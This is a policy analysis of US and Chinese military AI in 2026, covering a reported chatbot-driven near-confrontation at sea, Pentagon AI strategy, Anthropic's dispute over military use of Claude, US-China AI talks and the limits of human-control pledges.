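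CNN reported, based on four sources, that the U.S. nearly started a war with China after its military used AI to write a report. CNN could not find out what the ship involved was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) claims that the incident could have led to human extinction, but it relies on CNN for the facts, as do Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. An official who answered questions for The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* neither confirmed nor denied the story. The incident is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

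Even if CNN's account is right, war was not the likely result. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with China's agreement, and found nothing. China was furious, but the two countries didn't fight. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, and China is far stronger now than in 1993. Biddle's extinction scenario would still have required several more bad decisions by both governments.

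People were involved throughout the 2026 incident. An analyst trusted the chatbot, commanders trusted the analyst, and other officials caught the mistake only after the operation had begun. One of CNN's sources said AI lets people arrive at bad ideas faster.

### Dominance and restraint on paper

The United States openly seeks supremacy in AI. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". A year later his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an "AI Acceleration Strategy" to make America dominant in military AI. He planned to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military staff, according to Hindustan Times. Hegseth also wanted contracts to let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. He argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that doesn't always do what its users intend.

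None of this commits the United States to attacking anyone, since a government might want the strongest forces only to deter others. But the Pentagon seems to have distributed AI tools faster than it has set rules for using them. The Daily Beast, again citing CNN's sources, reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no common standard for checking their output.

China's official language is milder, although its army has some of the same ambitions. Chinese doctrine is that war will become "intelligentized", with AI shaping everything from surveillance to command. According to the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military, China wants to use data and AI to find weak points across an enemy's military system and strike them precisely. Chinese researchers have claimed that a planning system built on a DeepSeek model assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48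 seconds, but nobody has shown that it would work in a war.

In a 2021 paper for arms control talks at the United Nations, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These proposals may be sincere, but they also suit a country that is behind in AI, whereas a leading country benefits from having few rules. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

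### What companies can refuse

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Manson reports that after talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it. According to Anews, Trump also gave federal agencies six months to remove its technology from their systems. He announced this hours before the bombing of Iran began, so American forces could still use Claude in the war. Anthropic sued the government twice, and each side won at least one of the early rulings.

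The dispute gives little reason to think a company would prevent an attack on another state. Anthropic's conditions covered domestic surveillance and the human role in firing weapons, and its chief executive supports lethal American operations that respect them. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, with limits it described as similar. Anews reports, citing a person familiar with Maven, that the government could have used its legal powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to cut off access.

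Microsoft went further than Anthropic in September 2025, when it shut off some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper then reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud. A company's refusal can embarrass or delay a government, but it is much less likely to stop one that can find another supplier. A refusal would matter more if one company had the only superintelligence, but the government would then have a stronger reason to take control of that company.

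There is no well-known Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's refusal. China's 2017 intelligence law gives Chinese companies much less room to refuse their government, and a company that refused might not be able to say so publicly.

Companies can also restrict who gets their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest hacking models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. These measures mostly keep the models away from foreign states, because the company's own government can become an approved customer. They have no effect on models that anyone can download, such as the Alibaba model that the Russian malware used.

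### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name overstates the dialogue's ambition. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical in substance, though China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides would discuss risks and benefits, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

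The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Exchanging methods could help prevent accidents, but each government would have to decide how much to share, because a good test of a model's hacking ability also reveals what the government using it worries about. Six days later, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

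Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" without mentioning military operations (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The governments have not published a shared text, so the evidence for the military pledge is mainly Bessent's account.

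The incident channel may be more useful than the pledge. If it had existed in the spring, American officials could have asked China about the ship before sending anyone to board it. China might not have told the truth, and the Americans might not have believed the answer, but even a short delay would have given them more time to check the report.

### What human control would rule out

Promises of human control began with nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use them. Carrying out that agreement requires detailed rules, which the United States seems to have lacked. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command systems.

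Biden and Xi's principle also doesn't cover the use of AI to find or disable a rival's missiles, which is the danger most relevant to a disarming strike. A state could do this while leaving every decision about its own missiles to people. In June 2026 The New Republic argued that talk of keeping a "human in the loop" had drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

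Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to fill part of this gap. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes their proposals, including a common definition of "meaningful human control". The experts worry that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity and start a chain reaction if the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The table compares one of their proposals with what the two governments have reportedly agreed.

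| Rule | Status | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| People control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024 | Using AI to find or disable a rival's nuclear forces |
| Only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure | Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed it, but neither government has adopted it | The same cyberattacks, if a person orders them |
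| People take part in every major military operation | Trump and Xi agreed to it in 2026, according to Bessent | The American air campaign in Iran, as Central Command describes it |

These rules would reduce the risk of a war that nobody chose but do little to prevent a deliberate attack, because a leader who decided to use superintelligence against a rival would be the human involved.

### Weak targets and nuclear rivals

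Iran, Venezuela and the armed groups in Gaza, all attacked with the help of AI, had no nuclear weapons. The known uses of AI against nuclear powers are mostly espionage, though Ukraine also used it in its raid on Russian bombers. Fear of retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that the United States and China have not been at war. The United States also attacked weaker states long before it had AI, so the recent wars don't show that AI made it more aggressive.

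These cases are better evidence of how governments adopt the technology. American commanders started a major war with the help of a model that the president had just ordered them to phase out. If CNN's report is right, an analyst's chatbot query also set off a military operation before anyone had properly checked the answer. A government with superintelligence might be more careful because the stakes would be higher. But it might also be in more of a hurry, and its officials would have formed their habits using systems like Maven.

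The war on Iran gives an attacker little reason to expect that AI will help it disarm an enemy. The United States and Israel faced much weaker defences than China's or Russia's, killed Iran's supreme leader within a day and hit 13,000 targets within a month. But the leader's son took over, and Iran was still attacking American forces nine months later. The United States could bear those attacks because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would presumably find more of the targets, but a nuclear power could do far more damage in its first hour of retaliation than Iran did in nine months.
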